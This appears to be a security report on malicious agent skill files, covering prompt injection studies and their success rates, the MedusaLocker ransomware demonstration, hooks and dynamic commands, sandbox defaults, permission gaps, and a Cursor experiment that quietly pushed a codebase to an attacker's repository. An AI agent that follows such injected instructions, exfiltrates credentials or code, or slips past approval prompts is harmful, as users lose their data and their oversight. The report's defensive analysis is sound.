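| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5 | 37.4 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4 | 39.4 |
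| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7 | 31.0 |

Two of the models ran in both Codex and Claude Code. For GLM-5.1, attacks succeeded in 50.3% of cases in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code, but for MiniMax-M2.7 the rates were almost equal. The runtime matters, but neither one is safer with every model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced their tested models with newer ones.

Attacks that relied on misleading examples, summaries or reference material succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that required the agent to run altered programs or tools. In one case, a skill for drawing charts described a file of login details as information to include in the export. Codex with GPT-5.5 built the stock chart the user wanted and placed a username and password in the page's hidden code. The finished page would have looked normal.

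The attacks also made the agents less likely to fully complete their tasks. In a set of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of the tasks with clean skills and 31.7% with the altered ones. But 8 of the 19 attacked runs that fully completed the task also carried out the attack, so a completed task does not rule out a successful attack.

The highest rates come from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, published in August 2026 by Yang, Fu and colleagues. They worked with Transurban, a toll road operator, and tested two agents available to its staff. They had six language models each write a harmless-looking skill around every one of 471 real shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), which made 2,826 skills. The command typically appeared as a required step before the main work.

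The attack counted as successful if the agent tried to run the command. Across 5,629 completed runs, it succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% with Qwen Code. The ranges reflect two ways of counting. Three language models judged each run, but for Qwen Code they agreed no more than chance would predict, so the Qwen Code figure is less certain than its narrow range suggests. A blind check against human judgements supported the overall method.

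The rates are probably higher than *Skill-Inject*'s partly because Yang and colleagues built each skill around its attack rather than adding a line to an existing skill. They also tested no OpenAI or Anthropic model. Their most worrying finding may be that the agents rarely noticed a threat. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of all runs. Most failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to run it.

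### Evidence from newer models

None of these studies tested a skill attack on the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling in December 2026. The closest recent evidence is *Poisoned Skills* (2026), which put jailbreaks (text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) in agent instruction files. On average, the seven models tested complied with 0.5% of harmful requests when the instructions were harmless and 44.8% when the file was poisoned. Compliance with the poisoned file ranged from 13.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 68.9% for Gemma-4-26B. These are fairly recent models, but the experiment measured harmful answers rather than stolen files or unwanted commands.

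Tests on retrieved content cover more of the recent models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) placed injections in material that agents read while using tools, and compared two kinds of attack. Fixed-target attacks are meant to make the agent take an action chosen in advance, while near-target attacks are meant to make it do something close to what the user requested, such as producing an incorrect version of the requested result. On AgentDojo, a standard collection of such tests, a single fixed-target attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.7% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.8%. A single near-target attempt led to an incorrect result in 3.4% of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 13.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and these rates rose to 7.5% and 32.4% with three attempts.

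This suggests that newer models resist crude injections very well but are noticeably weaker against injections that fit the task. A hostile line in a skill usually fits the task, because the agent loaded the skill for that kind of work. The near-target attack success rates are therefore the better guide to the risk from skills, but they may understate it, because the model has reason to follow a skill's text.

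Attackers who can revise their text also do much better against newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections in web pages. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks and against GPT-5.5 in 0.49%. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 30.66% and 65.23%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used groups of cooperating AI agents as the attacker and found that injections succeeded against even the most robust models. More capable models were also better at taking part in these groups, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

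### Whether better models can solve the problem

*Skill-Inject* concludes that making models larger and more capable will not solve the problem. This seems too pessimistic for the obvious attacks. No company policy would make it right to encrypt a user's documents and send away the password, so the model already has enough information to refuse. The results vary from 8.5% to 68.3%, which shows that training can make a large difference.

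Resistance to injection doesn't always improve with model size, however. *INFUSE* (2026) also tested injections in outside content, and a language model judged that attacks had compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

The conclusion is more convincing for contextual instructions, because the model lacks information it needs. However intelligent it is, it cannot tell from the words "our central server" who owns the server. *Skill-Inject*'s own results show that supplying the missing information helps. Across the eleven models, a policy forbidding the action lowered the average rate from 42.5% to 30.3%. The rate fell further for two good models, from 30.2% to 6.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 26.6% to 7.2% for Opus 4.5, but rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

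These results may overstate how well the policies work, because the researchers wrote a separate warning for each instruction. Real companies have general rules, written before anyone has seen the attack, so an agent would have to work out whether using a "formatting service" or a "spelling check" counts as sending files outside the company.

An agent asked to correct a heading could also decline an upload because the task doesn't call for one, even without knowing who owns the server. In 10.1% of the runs where Qwen Code did not carry out the attack, it declined the command as unrelated to the task. But people often install skills to add steps they would not think to request, such as checking that every field in a PDF form is valid. An agent that did only what the user explicitly asked would lose much of the benefit of these skills.

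Jin and colleagues found this trade-off when they gave Codex a written security policy in separate, trusted files. Attacks succeeded less often, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. An agent could instead ask the user before any step that sends data elsewhere. At the second architecture firm, that would work only if the employee questioned whose server would receive the data.

Better models therefore can't decide every case on their own, but with accurate information about the company and the task, they could probably prevent many more attacks than the models in these experiments did.

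### What model-side defences can do

The two best-known ways to train a model to resist prompt injection are instruction hierarchies and structured queries. With an instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict, usually with the system prompt at the top and tool output at the bottom. With structured queries, the application marks trusted instructions and untrusted data as separate parts of the input, and developers train the model to obey only the trusted part. This imitates the two channels of a parameterized SQL query, but the separation isn't guaranteed because it depends on the model's training.

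With both methods, it is hard to classify the instructions that the skill's author wrote in SKILL.md. If the runtime marks the file as data, a well-trained model will ignore pdf-processing's useful advice along with anything harmful. If the runtime marks it as trusted, the harmful sentence gains the same authority as the rest.

A hierarchy could rank skills below the user and above web pages. This would help when a skill contradicts an explicit rule. If the user has told the agent never to send files off the computer, the model has a clear reason to refuse a skill's instruction to upload a backup. But most harmful instructions don't contradict an explicit rule, because few users think to mention backups when they ask for a change to a heading. A company can cover some of these cases with standing rules in the system prompt. The policies in *Skill-Inject* did essentially this, with mixed results.

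These defences are much better suited to content that a skill retrieves. When pdf-processing opens a tax form, the runtime can mark the form's text as data, and the model has no reason to obey a command inside it. The protection is incomplete. In *On Task, Off Track*, Meta-SecAlign, a model trained specifically to ignore instructions in data, failed against 1.6% of the fixed-target attacks on AgentDojo, but against 9.6% of the near-target attacks that led to an incorrect result, or 21.5% with three attempts. Claude Opus 5 did better on both kinds of attack.

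The skill's author can also blur the distinction between data and instructions. A web page referenced in FORMS.md only for looking up field names is data, but it becomes part of the instructions if the author tells the agent to follow the steps on it.

Stricter designs work out the permitted steps from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, so a web page or document cannot add a step even if the model fails to resist an injected instruction. *Skill-Inject* notes that skills break this design because they add instructions after the user has made the request. A runtime could include the skill when it plans the steps, which would still prevent a malicious tax form from adding an upload, but an upload written into SKILL.md would become part of the plan.

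## Running bundled scripts and how far they are isolated

An attacker can also put the upload in a script such as fill_form.py. *Skill-Inject* found that agents often run such scripts without reading them. Once a script has started, the model can't refuse parts of it, so any limit has to come from the machine running the script.

### One script run, step by step

Suppose a user working on their own computer asks an agent to fill in a tax form with pdf-processing.

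1. The agent opens FORMS.md, which tells it to run `scripts/fill_form.py` on the form.
2. The model writes a command for the shell, the program that starts other programs from typed commands.
3. The runtime decides whether to run the command, sometimes after asking the user.
4. The operating system starts Python, which reads the script from disk. Without a sandbox, the script has the rights of the user's account and can open any file the user can open.
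5. The script saves a completed form and prints a short message, such as "Validation passed".
6. The runtime adds the message to the context window, and the model carries on.

The model's context includes the script's path and printed output, but not what the code did. This is deliberate and saves tokens, since a 300-line script might take 3,000 tokens to read, while its printed output takes only a few. Anthropic also notes that running a ready-made script is much more efficient than having Claude write equivalent code each time.

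An agent can read a bundled script before running it, with the same tool it used to open FORMS.md. But Anthropic's guide to skills in Claude Code labels a sample script "executed, not loaded" and doesn't require the agent to read scripts before running them. Codex relies on approvals and isolation instead, according to OpenAI's guide *Agent approvals & security*. A user can tell the agent to read every script first, but the agent might skip that step.

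The printed message is also a risk because the script's author controls it. Instead of "Validation passed", a hostile script could print that the form is damaged and that the agent should email it to a repair service. The model would receive this as tool output, and an agent with email access might follow the instruction even if the script itself could not reach the network.

### The MedusaLocker demonstration

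Reading a script doesn't help much if the script downloads its harmful code when it runs. Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, demonstrated this for the security company Cato Networks with one of Anthropic's open-source skills, which makes animated GIFs. Cherny added a small function that seemed to tidy up the finished image but actually downloaded and ran another script. In a controlled test environment, that script launched MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, which encrypted the files there.

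The user saw an approval request and code that looked like an ordinary GIF tool. After the user approved it, the download and encryption ran without another prompt or warning. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude had reviewed the visible code before running it but could not see what the script would download. Cherny had asked Claude Code where in the skill to put the added function.

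Cato Networks reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are designed to execute code, that users see a warning before a skill runs, and that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. It gave Axios the same answer in December. Cherny agreed that skills need to run code, but objected that a single approval also covered later downloads, file changes and network connections that the user never saw.

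Anthropic is right that this was not a flaw in the usual sense, since any program the user ran could have done the same. But Anthropic expects a lot of users, because the only clue was a function that downloaded and ran something, as many legitimate installers do. Cherny's report gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often Claude would miss it.

Cherny recommends running Claude Code in a sandbox or virtual machine with limited file and network access. A sandbox that blocked the download would have stopped this attack before the ransomware reached the computer.

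### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

In the GIF attack, Claude at least had a chance to look at the script. Claude Code also has a feature called dynamic context injection, which runs a command before the model sees the skill's instructions. The author writes the command in SKILL.md between backticks, with an exclamation mark in front:

```
Current changes:

!`git diff HEAD`

Summarise these changes in a few bullet points.
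```

`git diff HEAD` lists the edits to a project since its last recorded version. When the user or the model invokes the skill, Claude Code runs this command, replaces the line containing it with the output, and passes the finished text to the model. The model receives the edits but not the command.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions therefore doesn't help with a hostile command in this position. An attacker also has more reason to write a persuasive description, because if it gets the model to choose the skill, Claude Code reaches the command before the model has read any of the instructions.

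The output can also carry an injection. One of Anthropic's examples inserts the comments on a pull request (a proposed change to a project) among the skill's own instructions. On a public project, strangers can often write these comments. Claude Code does not search the output for further commands, so a comment can't use the same syntax to run one, but it could still contain an English sentence that the model follows.

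Anthropic's description of the feature doesn't mention an approval prompt for these commands. But its pull-request example pre-approves the command-line tool it uses, which suggests that ordinary permission rules may apply. The clearest control is the `disableSkillShellExecution` setting, which replaces each command with a notice that policy has disabled it. It covers skills from users, projects and plugins, but not those bundled with Claude Code or installed by an organisation's administrators. Administrators can enforce the setting so that users can't turn it off. The feature itself doesn't work in claude.ai chats or through the API.

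### Hooks that stay active after the skill has run

A Claude Code skill can also include hooks, which are actions the runtime takes automatically at certain events. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a skill that runs a security check before each shell command. A hook can run a program or send details of the event to a web address, so a hostile skill could use one to report every command the agent runs.

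Claude Code registers a skill's hooks when the user or the model invokes the skill, and keeps running them for the rest of the session. If someone uses pdf-processing in the morning, its hooks could still run that afternoon during unrelated work in the same session. An author can make a hook stop after its first successful run, but a hostile author has no reason to do so.

Hooks also run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox, with the user's full access. In a non-interactive run, which developers often use for automated jobs, Claude Code registers a project skill's hooks even if the user has never marked the folder as trusted.

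Users can type `/hooks` to see which hooks are active and where they came from. The `disableAllHooks` setting turns them off, but a project's settings can override it if it is set in a user's personal settings. Setting it on the command line when starting Claude Code avoids this. Administrators have a stricter option that accepts hooks only from plugins, bundled skills and skills that they have installed.

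### Where scripts run by default

The table gives the defaults for six environments from each company's documentation, with the month it describes.

| Environment | Where scripts run | Sandbox or other isolation | Network access | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic's container | On | None | September 2026 |
| claude.ai | Anthropic's virtual machine | On | Full, partial or none, depending on settings | September 2026 |
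| Claude Code | User's computer | Off | Same as the user's other programs | October 2026 |
| Codex, local | User's computer | On | Off | June 2026 |
| Codex, cloud | OpenAI's container | On | Off while the agent works | June 2026 |
| OpenClaw | User's computer | Off | Same as the user's other programs | June 2026 |

The Claude API is the most restrictive of Anthropic's products. As Anthropic's *Code execution tool* explains, scripts can use only the libraries already in the container, because they can't download others. Each request gets a new container unless the developer chooses to reuse an earlier one. Reuse is convenient for long tasks, but a file that a bad script changed during one request could affect the next.

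On claude.ai, network access depends on user or administrator settings, so the same skill might be able to send data out for one colleague but not for another.

Claude Code has a sandbox, but users have to turn it on with the `/sandbox` command. By default, the sandbox lets commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The list of permitted internet addresses starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a new one. The operating system enforces these limits on each shell command and on any program that command starts, so the second script in the MedusaLocker attack would have faced the same limits as the first.

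The sandbox also protects the files that Claude Code loads its settings, hooks and project skills from, even when they are inside the working folder. Otherwise, a script could give itself more permissions for the next session.

Users could easily miss two gaps in the sandbox. It doesn't work on Windows unless Claude Code runs inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

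OpenAI's Codex has safer defaults. On the user's computer, it runs commands in a sandbox where they have no network access and can write only to the current workspace. Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network or edits files elsewhere. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install software, and the agent then works offline. Before the agent starts, Codex removes any passwords or keys that the user configured for the setup phase.

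OpenClaw, which also runs on the user's own machine, leaves sandboxing off by default. If the user turns it on, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a Docker container with no network access and, unless configured otherwise, a workspace separate from the agent's usual one. OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.6.9 still calls sandboxing optional and warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary".

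For someone trying a skill from a stranger, Codex's defaults are clearly better than those of Claude Code or OpenClaw, although users can loosen or tighten all three. Stricter defaults can also break tools people need. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, Docker and most database connections fail, so people who use them every day have a good reason to make exceptions.

### What a sandbox can stop

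The next table shows what a hostile version of fill_form.py could do on a user's computer if the user keeps the ordinary approval prompts and changes no other settings.

| What the script tries to do | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the form to an unknown server | Possible | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Encrypt files outside the project | Possible | Needs approval | Needs approval |
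| Read a password file elsewhere on the computer | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Encrypt files in the project | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Put the wrong bank account number on the form | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A sandbox is most useful against the first two actions, because a script for filling in forms has no need to do either.

Approving commands weakens that protection. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" unless they have already created a rule that allows the command. Someone who allows all Python commands to avoid interruptions could let fill_form.py run outside the sandbox without seeing a prompt. Users can turn off these retries with strict sandbox mode.

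### Passwords and other files the script can read

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of such files to block, so users have to name them themselves or turn on a setting that blocks reading outside the working folders. Codex similarly lets users create profiles that make chosen files unreadable while still allowing the agent to edit the workspace.

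A script that reads a password does limited damage if it can't send the password anywhere, which is why Anthropic recommends restricting both file and network access. But the script could still print the password, and the runtime would then add it to the context window and send it to the model provider. An injected instruction might also get the agent to send the password out another way, such as through the link in Schmotz and colleagues' experiment.

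Claude Code can also mask a password or key. The script receives a placeholder, and a separate program (a proxy) inserts the real value only in requests to websites the user has approved. A script can then use a GitHub key without being able to read it, but it can still misuse the key on GitHub, for example by deleting a project the key allows it to delete.

### Network addresses the task needs

Some skills need network access, for example to publish a website through a hosting company or download templates from GitHub. Allowing access to GitHub for downloads also lets a script upload files there, perhaps to an attacker's account. Anthropic warns specifically about this kind of broad permission.

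Claude Code's network filter checks the name of the website a program asks for, but by default it doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish downloading a template from uploading a contract. A program can sometimes also hide its real destination behind an approved name. Organisations that need a stricter check can inspect the traffic with their own proxy, which takes considerably more work to set up.

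For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This policy makes sense for a company with staff to maintain the list. A person using pdf-processing at home would do better to leave network access off, because filling in a form doesn't require it.

### Tools and files that escape the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for opening files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. If the user blocks shell commands from reading a password file, the agent may still be able to open it with its file-reading tool. A malicious instruction in FORMS.md could therefore get the agent to read the password file, even though the sandbox would stop fill_form.py from reading it.

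Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine closes this gap, because the file tools and hooks are then inside the boundary too. Anthropic says people who turn off permission prompts should always do this. A virtual machine gives the strongest isolation because it has its own kernel.

Files can still carry an attack out of any of these environments. If the agent can edit a project, a malicious script can add a harmful line to a program in it. The line does no harm until the user runs the program outside the isolated environment, with full access to the computer. Anthropic advises that after an unattended session, users review every folder they left writable.

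The altered tax form is harder to catch. The script needs to read the user's details and write the completed PDF, so a sandbox that blocked either would also stop it from filling in the form. If the script changes one digit of the bank account number, it still touches only the files it is supposed to, so the user has to compare the finished form with the original details to notice.

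## What a user approves when installing a skill

The consent gap is the difference between what a user thinks they are approving when they install a skill and what the skill can make the agent do. For example, someone who installs pdf-processing expects the agent to read PDFs and fill in forms, but the skill can make it do much more.

### Declared and possible actions

Li and colleagues describe the gap with two sets. A contains every action the agent can take, such as editing files, connecting to the network and starting programs. D, the declared scope, is the subset of A covered by the skill's description and its optional header fields. The actions in A but not in D, written A \ D, are those the skill can cause without having declared them.

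The table sorts some actions for pdf-processing on a computer with no sandbox. D comes from the description alone: "Reads text from PDFs and fills in PDF forms."

| Action | Set | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax form the user names | D | None |
| Save a completed copy of the form | D | None |
| Put the wrong bank account number on the form | D, as part of filling it in | Serious |
| Create a temporary file | A \ D | None |
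| Read saved passwords | A \ D | Serious |
| Upload a contract to an unknown server | A \ D | Serious |
| Add a standing instruction to CLAUDE.md | A \ D | Depends on the instruction |

The size of the gap doesn't measure danger well, because the gap includes the harmless temporary file but not the harmful wrong account number. A also depends on the runtime, and is much smaller in the Claude API's container than on the user's own computer.

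D is harder to define. Li and colleagues count the tools named in the header as part of it, and the sample header for pdf-processing names `Bash(python:*)`, which covers any Python command. A Python program can read passwords and upload contracts, so on a literal reading the author has declared nearly everything in the table and the gap almost disappears. But the user still expects a tool for PDF forms, so the notation is more useful if D includes only what a user would reasonably understand from the declaration.

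Li and colleagues add that a single approval at installation covers every kind of action in all later sessions, and remains in force even if the skill's content changes. In its ordinary mode, Claude Code asks before it runs many commands, including those a skill suggests, so their further claim that the agent acts without asking the user about each action is too sweeping. Installing a skill gives its author influence over the agent, but whether the agent needs the user's permission to act depends on the runtime, the user's settings and sometimes the skill's own header.

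### What `allowed-tools` does

The Agent Skills specification describes `allowed-tools` as a list of "pre-approved" tools, which is not a complete list of the tools a skill can use. But the field's name suggests a limit, and many readers would take `allowed-tools: Read` to mean that a skill can only read files. The specification also calls the listed tools ones the skill "may use", which makes this mistake easier.

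According to Anthropic, the `allowed-tools` field in Claude Code lets the agent use the listed tools without asking, but every other tool stays available under the user's normal permission rules. A skill with `allowed-tools: Read` can therefore still lead the agent to run shell commands, although the agent may have to ask first.

The advance approval lasts from when the user or the model invokes the skill until the user's next message. The skill's instructions stay in the context window after the approval ends. Invoking the skill again renews the approval. For a skill in a project folder, the approval takes effect only after the user accepts a dialog that marks the folder as trusted. Anthropic advises people to review a project's skills before accepting, because a skill "can grant itself broad tool access".

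In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field turns off permission prompts for the tools it lists, so a runtime that ignores the field shows the user more prompts and is safer. Li and colleagues instead treat the field as a restriction that some runtimes enforce and others ignore, leaving the user with false confidence. Applied to Claude Code, this mistake could matter in a review, because someone who reads a long `allowed-tools` list as a careful set of limits would be reassured by the line that turns off the prompts.

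Claude Code has a field that removes tools, `disallowed-tools`, but it isn't part of the standard. Its effect lasts only until the user's next message, and like `disable-model-invocation`, it does nothing to stop a hostile author.

Li and colleagues also report that the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents, doesn't read `allowed-tools` at all. This matches Anthropic's older guidance that the field worked only in the Claude Code command-line program. By November 2026, Anthropic had changed its guidance to describe the field as a way to approve tools in advance in SDK sessions too. Developers who relied on the old behaviour should check which of their skills can now skip a prompt.

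In *agent-sdk 0.10.0*, a Rust library not made by Anthropic, a skill's tool list limits which tools the agent can use. If the list names any tools, the agent can use only those and a separate set of allowed tools, minus any that the skill denies. A tool list can therefore loosen control in one runtime and tighten it in another, and the user can't tell which from the skill folder.

Evans (2026), in *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, tested the field in Claude Code for the security company HiddenLayer. The test skill summarised web pages, and its header approved a network command in advance. Claude Code asked permission to fetch the page the user wanted, then contacted a second address through the shell without asking. Earlier researchers had found that Claude Code still asked in such cases, so Evans suspects that its behaviour has changed.

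Skill authors can write the approval narrowly or broadly. One of Anthropic's examples approves a single bundled script that draws a chart. Another, which maps a project's files, approves every Python 3 command, although the skill needs only one script. The narrow form is better, but even a rule that names a single script, such as fill_form.py, approves whatever the code in that file does.

According to Anthropic, an organisation's administrators can make Claude Code ignore the approvals that authors put in skill headers by turning on the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting.

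### Prompts while the agent works

A prompt narrows the consent gap if it describes an action to the user beforehand. This works reasonably well when the request shows the action, such as an edit to a named file or an upload to a named address, but badly for bundled scripts. A request to run fill_form.py on a tax form looks the same whether the script only fills in the form or also copies it elsewhere.

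Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also asks the user to approve the skill itself. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, it asks the user to confirm the source when they install a skill from a web address, and to approve each activation of a skill. Google explains in its overview that the activation prompt shows the skill's name, its purpose and the folder it will gain access to. This would help a user notice if pdf-processing tried to activate during work on an email. The prompt doesn't list the actions in the skill's instructions, so a user who does want a form filled in learns little from it.

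People can also approve a skill without seeing its most important parts. Evans found that Claude Code's slash menu shows a skill's name and description but not `when_to_use`, another header field that the model reads. The registries ClawHub and skills.sh also hid every header field except the name and description unless the user opened the raw SKILL.md file. A user could read a skill's page, install it and never learn that `allowed-tools` turned off some permission prompts.

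A Claude Code header can specify which model reads the instructions. In Evans's tests, the agent sometimes refused a suspicious instruction and reported it to the user, but the refusals stopped when the header set a less capable model and lower effort. The same fields can also waste money. A simple web summary cost $0.0274 with the small model Haiku at low effort and $0.1451 with Opus at high effort. Anyone reviewing a skill should therefore read the whole header, including fields that seem to be about performance.

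Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Li and colleagues argue that very detailed permission prompts would have this effect, though they give no measurements for skills. Their argument is plausible, because someone who fills in ten forms a day with Gemini CLI would approve pdf-processing ten times a day, and by the second week would probably do so without reading the prompt.

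Users who tire of prompts can turn most of them off. Anthropic describes the order in which the Agent SDK checks a request to use a tool:

1. If a deny rule matches, the runtime blocks the request.
2. The permission mode then applies. `acceptEdits` approves file operations, and `bypassPermissions` approves everything that gets this far.
3. If the mode doesn't settle the matter, an allow rule can approve the request.
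4. Otherwise, the developer's own program decides, for example by asking the user.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, `allowed-tools` makes little difference because few prompts remain for it to remove. The consent gap then covers everything that deny rules and any sandbox don't block. Auto mode is less drastic because a classifier (a model that reviews the agent's actions) takes over most of the user's decisions. Anthropic warns that auto, plan and `bypassPermissions` modes can approve a custom tool before the developer's own check, so that check may not run even if the developer has marked the tool "always ask".

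Deny rules are the most dependable of these controls because they hold in every mode and the user or administrator writes them. But they apply only to the request the agent makes, so a rule against one download program doesn't stop a Python script from opening the same connection. A user who turns off prompts therefore also needs a sandbox.

### A codebase sent out through ordinary commands

*007*, from the research lab of the security company Mitiga, describes a February 2026 experiment with a skill presented as a guide to writing software tests. The researchers loaded the skill into Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked the agent to follow it. The experiment used only commands that many developers run every day.

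The agent wrote good tests, but it also copied the whole project to a public repository that stood in for an attacker's and opened a pull request there. The skill listed this step in its "Definition of Done", a common software term for the conditions a task must meet to count as finished, so the agent checked that the copy had succeeded before reporting that the tests were complete.

The first version of the skill interrupted the user too often, so the researchers asked Cursor to make the instructions quieter. Cursor helped, including by writing a list of commands to allow. With the final version, the user had to respond only four times. Cursor's skill-audit.log file was empty after two runs.

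Mitiga doesn't explain what Cursor normally records in that log, so the file may be empty just because the log doesn't cover this kind of action. The copying did leave traces elsewhere, including a public pull request under the name Cursor Agent. Li and colleagues seem right that even a complete log might not have raised an alarm, because developers send code to GitHub all the time. An investigator would need to know which repository this skill should have used, and skills don't have to declare one.

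Li and colleagues also write that Mitiga published the skill on skills.sh and inflated its popularity there. Mitiga presents that part only as a scenario for how an attacker might spread such a skill. The experiment shows that the technique worked in Mitiga's own copy of Cursor. It gives no success rate and doesn't show that any outside developer lost code.

When approving a request to "push" code (send it to a repository), the user has to check the destination. The request looks routine at the end of a programming task, even when the repository belongs to someone else. A fixed list of permitted repositories would be more reliable than another approval prompt.

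### Changes that outlast the skill

A hostile pdf-processing skill could add a line to a standing instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, telling the agent to save a copy of every finished document in a shared folder. The next week, in a session unrelated to PDFs, the runtime would load the line and the agent might follow it. The line would remain even if the user deleted the skill.

Li and colleagues point out that the agent can't tell an entry the user wrote from one a skill inserted. The user may not spot the difference either, since these files often contain dozens of short rules that several people added over many months.

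Evans demonstrated a similar effect with Claude Code's project memory, which the agent uses to carry information into later sessions. Claude Code normally asks before it writes to a file, but it did not ask before creating a memory file, even though the writing tool wasn't approved in the skill's header. When the user asked for a list of files, the agent also stored a hidden instruction. From then on, the agent added a malicious script to each web page it wrote in that project, and deleting or changing the skill did not stop it.

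Changes to settings files can do more damage than changes to instructions, because the runtime acts on settings directly. A changed setting might approve dangerous commands in advance, add a hook or send the agent's traffic through another computer. Evans found that settings were better protected, since in some cases Claude Code still prompted the user before the skill could write to a project's settings, even when `allowed-tools` listed the writing tool.

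Runtimes can't just forbid all lasting changes, because some legitimate skills need to make them. For example, Claude Code's bundled `/verify` skill can create a project skill that records how to build and start an application, so later sessions don't have to work it out again. Li and colleagues recommend making configuration files read-only during normal work and asking the user to confirm any change. They also suggest comparing cryptographic checksums, short values that change when a file changes, to detect unapproved edits.

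Such a confirmation should cause little fatigue, since most skills would never trigger it. It would help most if it showed the exact text the skill would add. The prompt "Allow pdf-processing to edit CLAUDE.md?" gives the user much less information to judge by than the sentence about copying documents to a shared folder.

After removing a suspicious skill, a user should also check the project's instruction files, memory, settings and other skills. Version control makes this easier for files inside a project because it shows who changed each line and when. Personal instruction files usually have no such history, so the user may have to read them in full.

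### Two patched flaws in project settings

Two flaws in Claude Code show what a hostile settings file could do. The security company Check Point disclosed both in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them. Both attacks began when the user opened a project folder in which the attacker had already placed the harmful configuration, rather than with a skill.

| Flaw | What the project's configuration could do | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in |
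|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Run shell commands through hooks before the trust dialog appeared, or approve every tool server in the project and so start one the attacker controlled | 8.7 | Version 1.0.111, October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, so that an attacker received them along with the user's access credentials | 5.3 | Version 2.0.65, January 2026 |

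In both cases Claude Code acted on the project's settings before the user could object. Li and colleagues classify these flaws as mistakes in one product, whereas they trace the consent gap to the skill format. Without any change to the standard, a runtime can wait for the user's approval before it applies a project's settings. OWASP notes that months passed between the fixes and the public disclosure, so users who hadn't updated didn't know they were at risk.

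Even with the patches, the user still has to decide whether to trust the folder. In Claude Code, accepting the trust dialog activates the project's permission rules and the advance approvals in its skills. It also allows a project skill folder to load as a plugin, which can bring its own hooks and tool servers. The user approves all of this with one click, but would have to open separate files to inspect it.

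Attackers have continued to use this kind of configuration. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) covers six months of research into skills, hooks, CLAUDE.md files and similar material. It reports settings that sent Claude's traffic through computers the attackers controlled, and others that bypassed permission checks. A skill that gained write access to a project's settings could try to add the same lines, so the two flaws are relevant to skills even though neither attack used one.

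### Making declarations binding

The most direct way to close the consent gap is to make the runtime hold a skill to its declaration. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the skill could then cause only the actions in D. The standard would need new header fields, and for pdf-processing they might look like this:

```
permissions:
  read: the PDF the user selects
  write: completed-forms/
  network: none
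  run: scripts/fill_form.py
```

This example is hypothetical, and current runtimes would not enforce it. OWASP recommends a similar list covering files, network access, shell commands and tools, and says runtimes should reject any skill without one. It recommends that network permissions name specific websites, because a yes-or-no permission would let a skill that needs one site contact all of them. It also recommends giving each skill its own credentials and more closely reviewing any skill that asks to change the agent's instruction or memory files.

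A skill's declaration of what it will access protects the user only if the runtime enforces it. OWASP describes an attack in which the author declares that a skill doesn't use the network while its script contacts an outside server. Enforcement would block that connection, but without it the false declaration just reassures the user.

Li and colleagues propose that the user approve each class of action at installation, and that the skill's declared scope determine how strict the sandbox is. They expect the main burden to fall on skill authors, who would have to write down needs that they now leave unstated. They also want a set of tests to show which declarations each runtime enforces. Both they and OWASP present these ideas as recommendations, and neither reports trials of a working system.

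The Rust library's tool list and ChatGPT plugins are partial precedents. The tool list limits which tools an agent can use, but it is a coarse control, because a list that includes the shell permits nearly everything in A. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had much stricter controls. Each plugin came with a description of the exact operations the model could request, ran its code on its provider's servers, and had to pass a review before publication.

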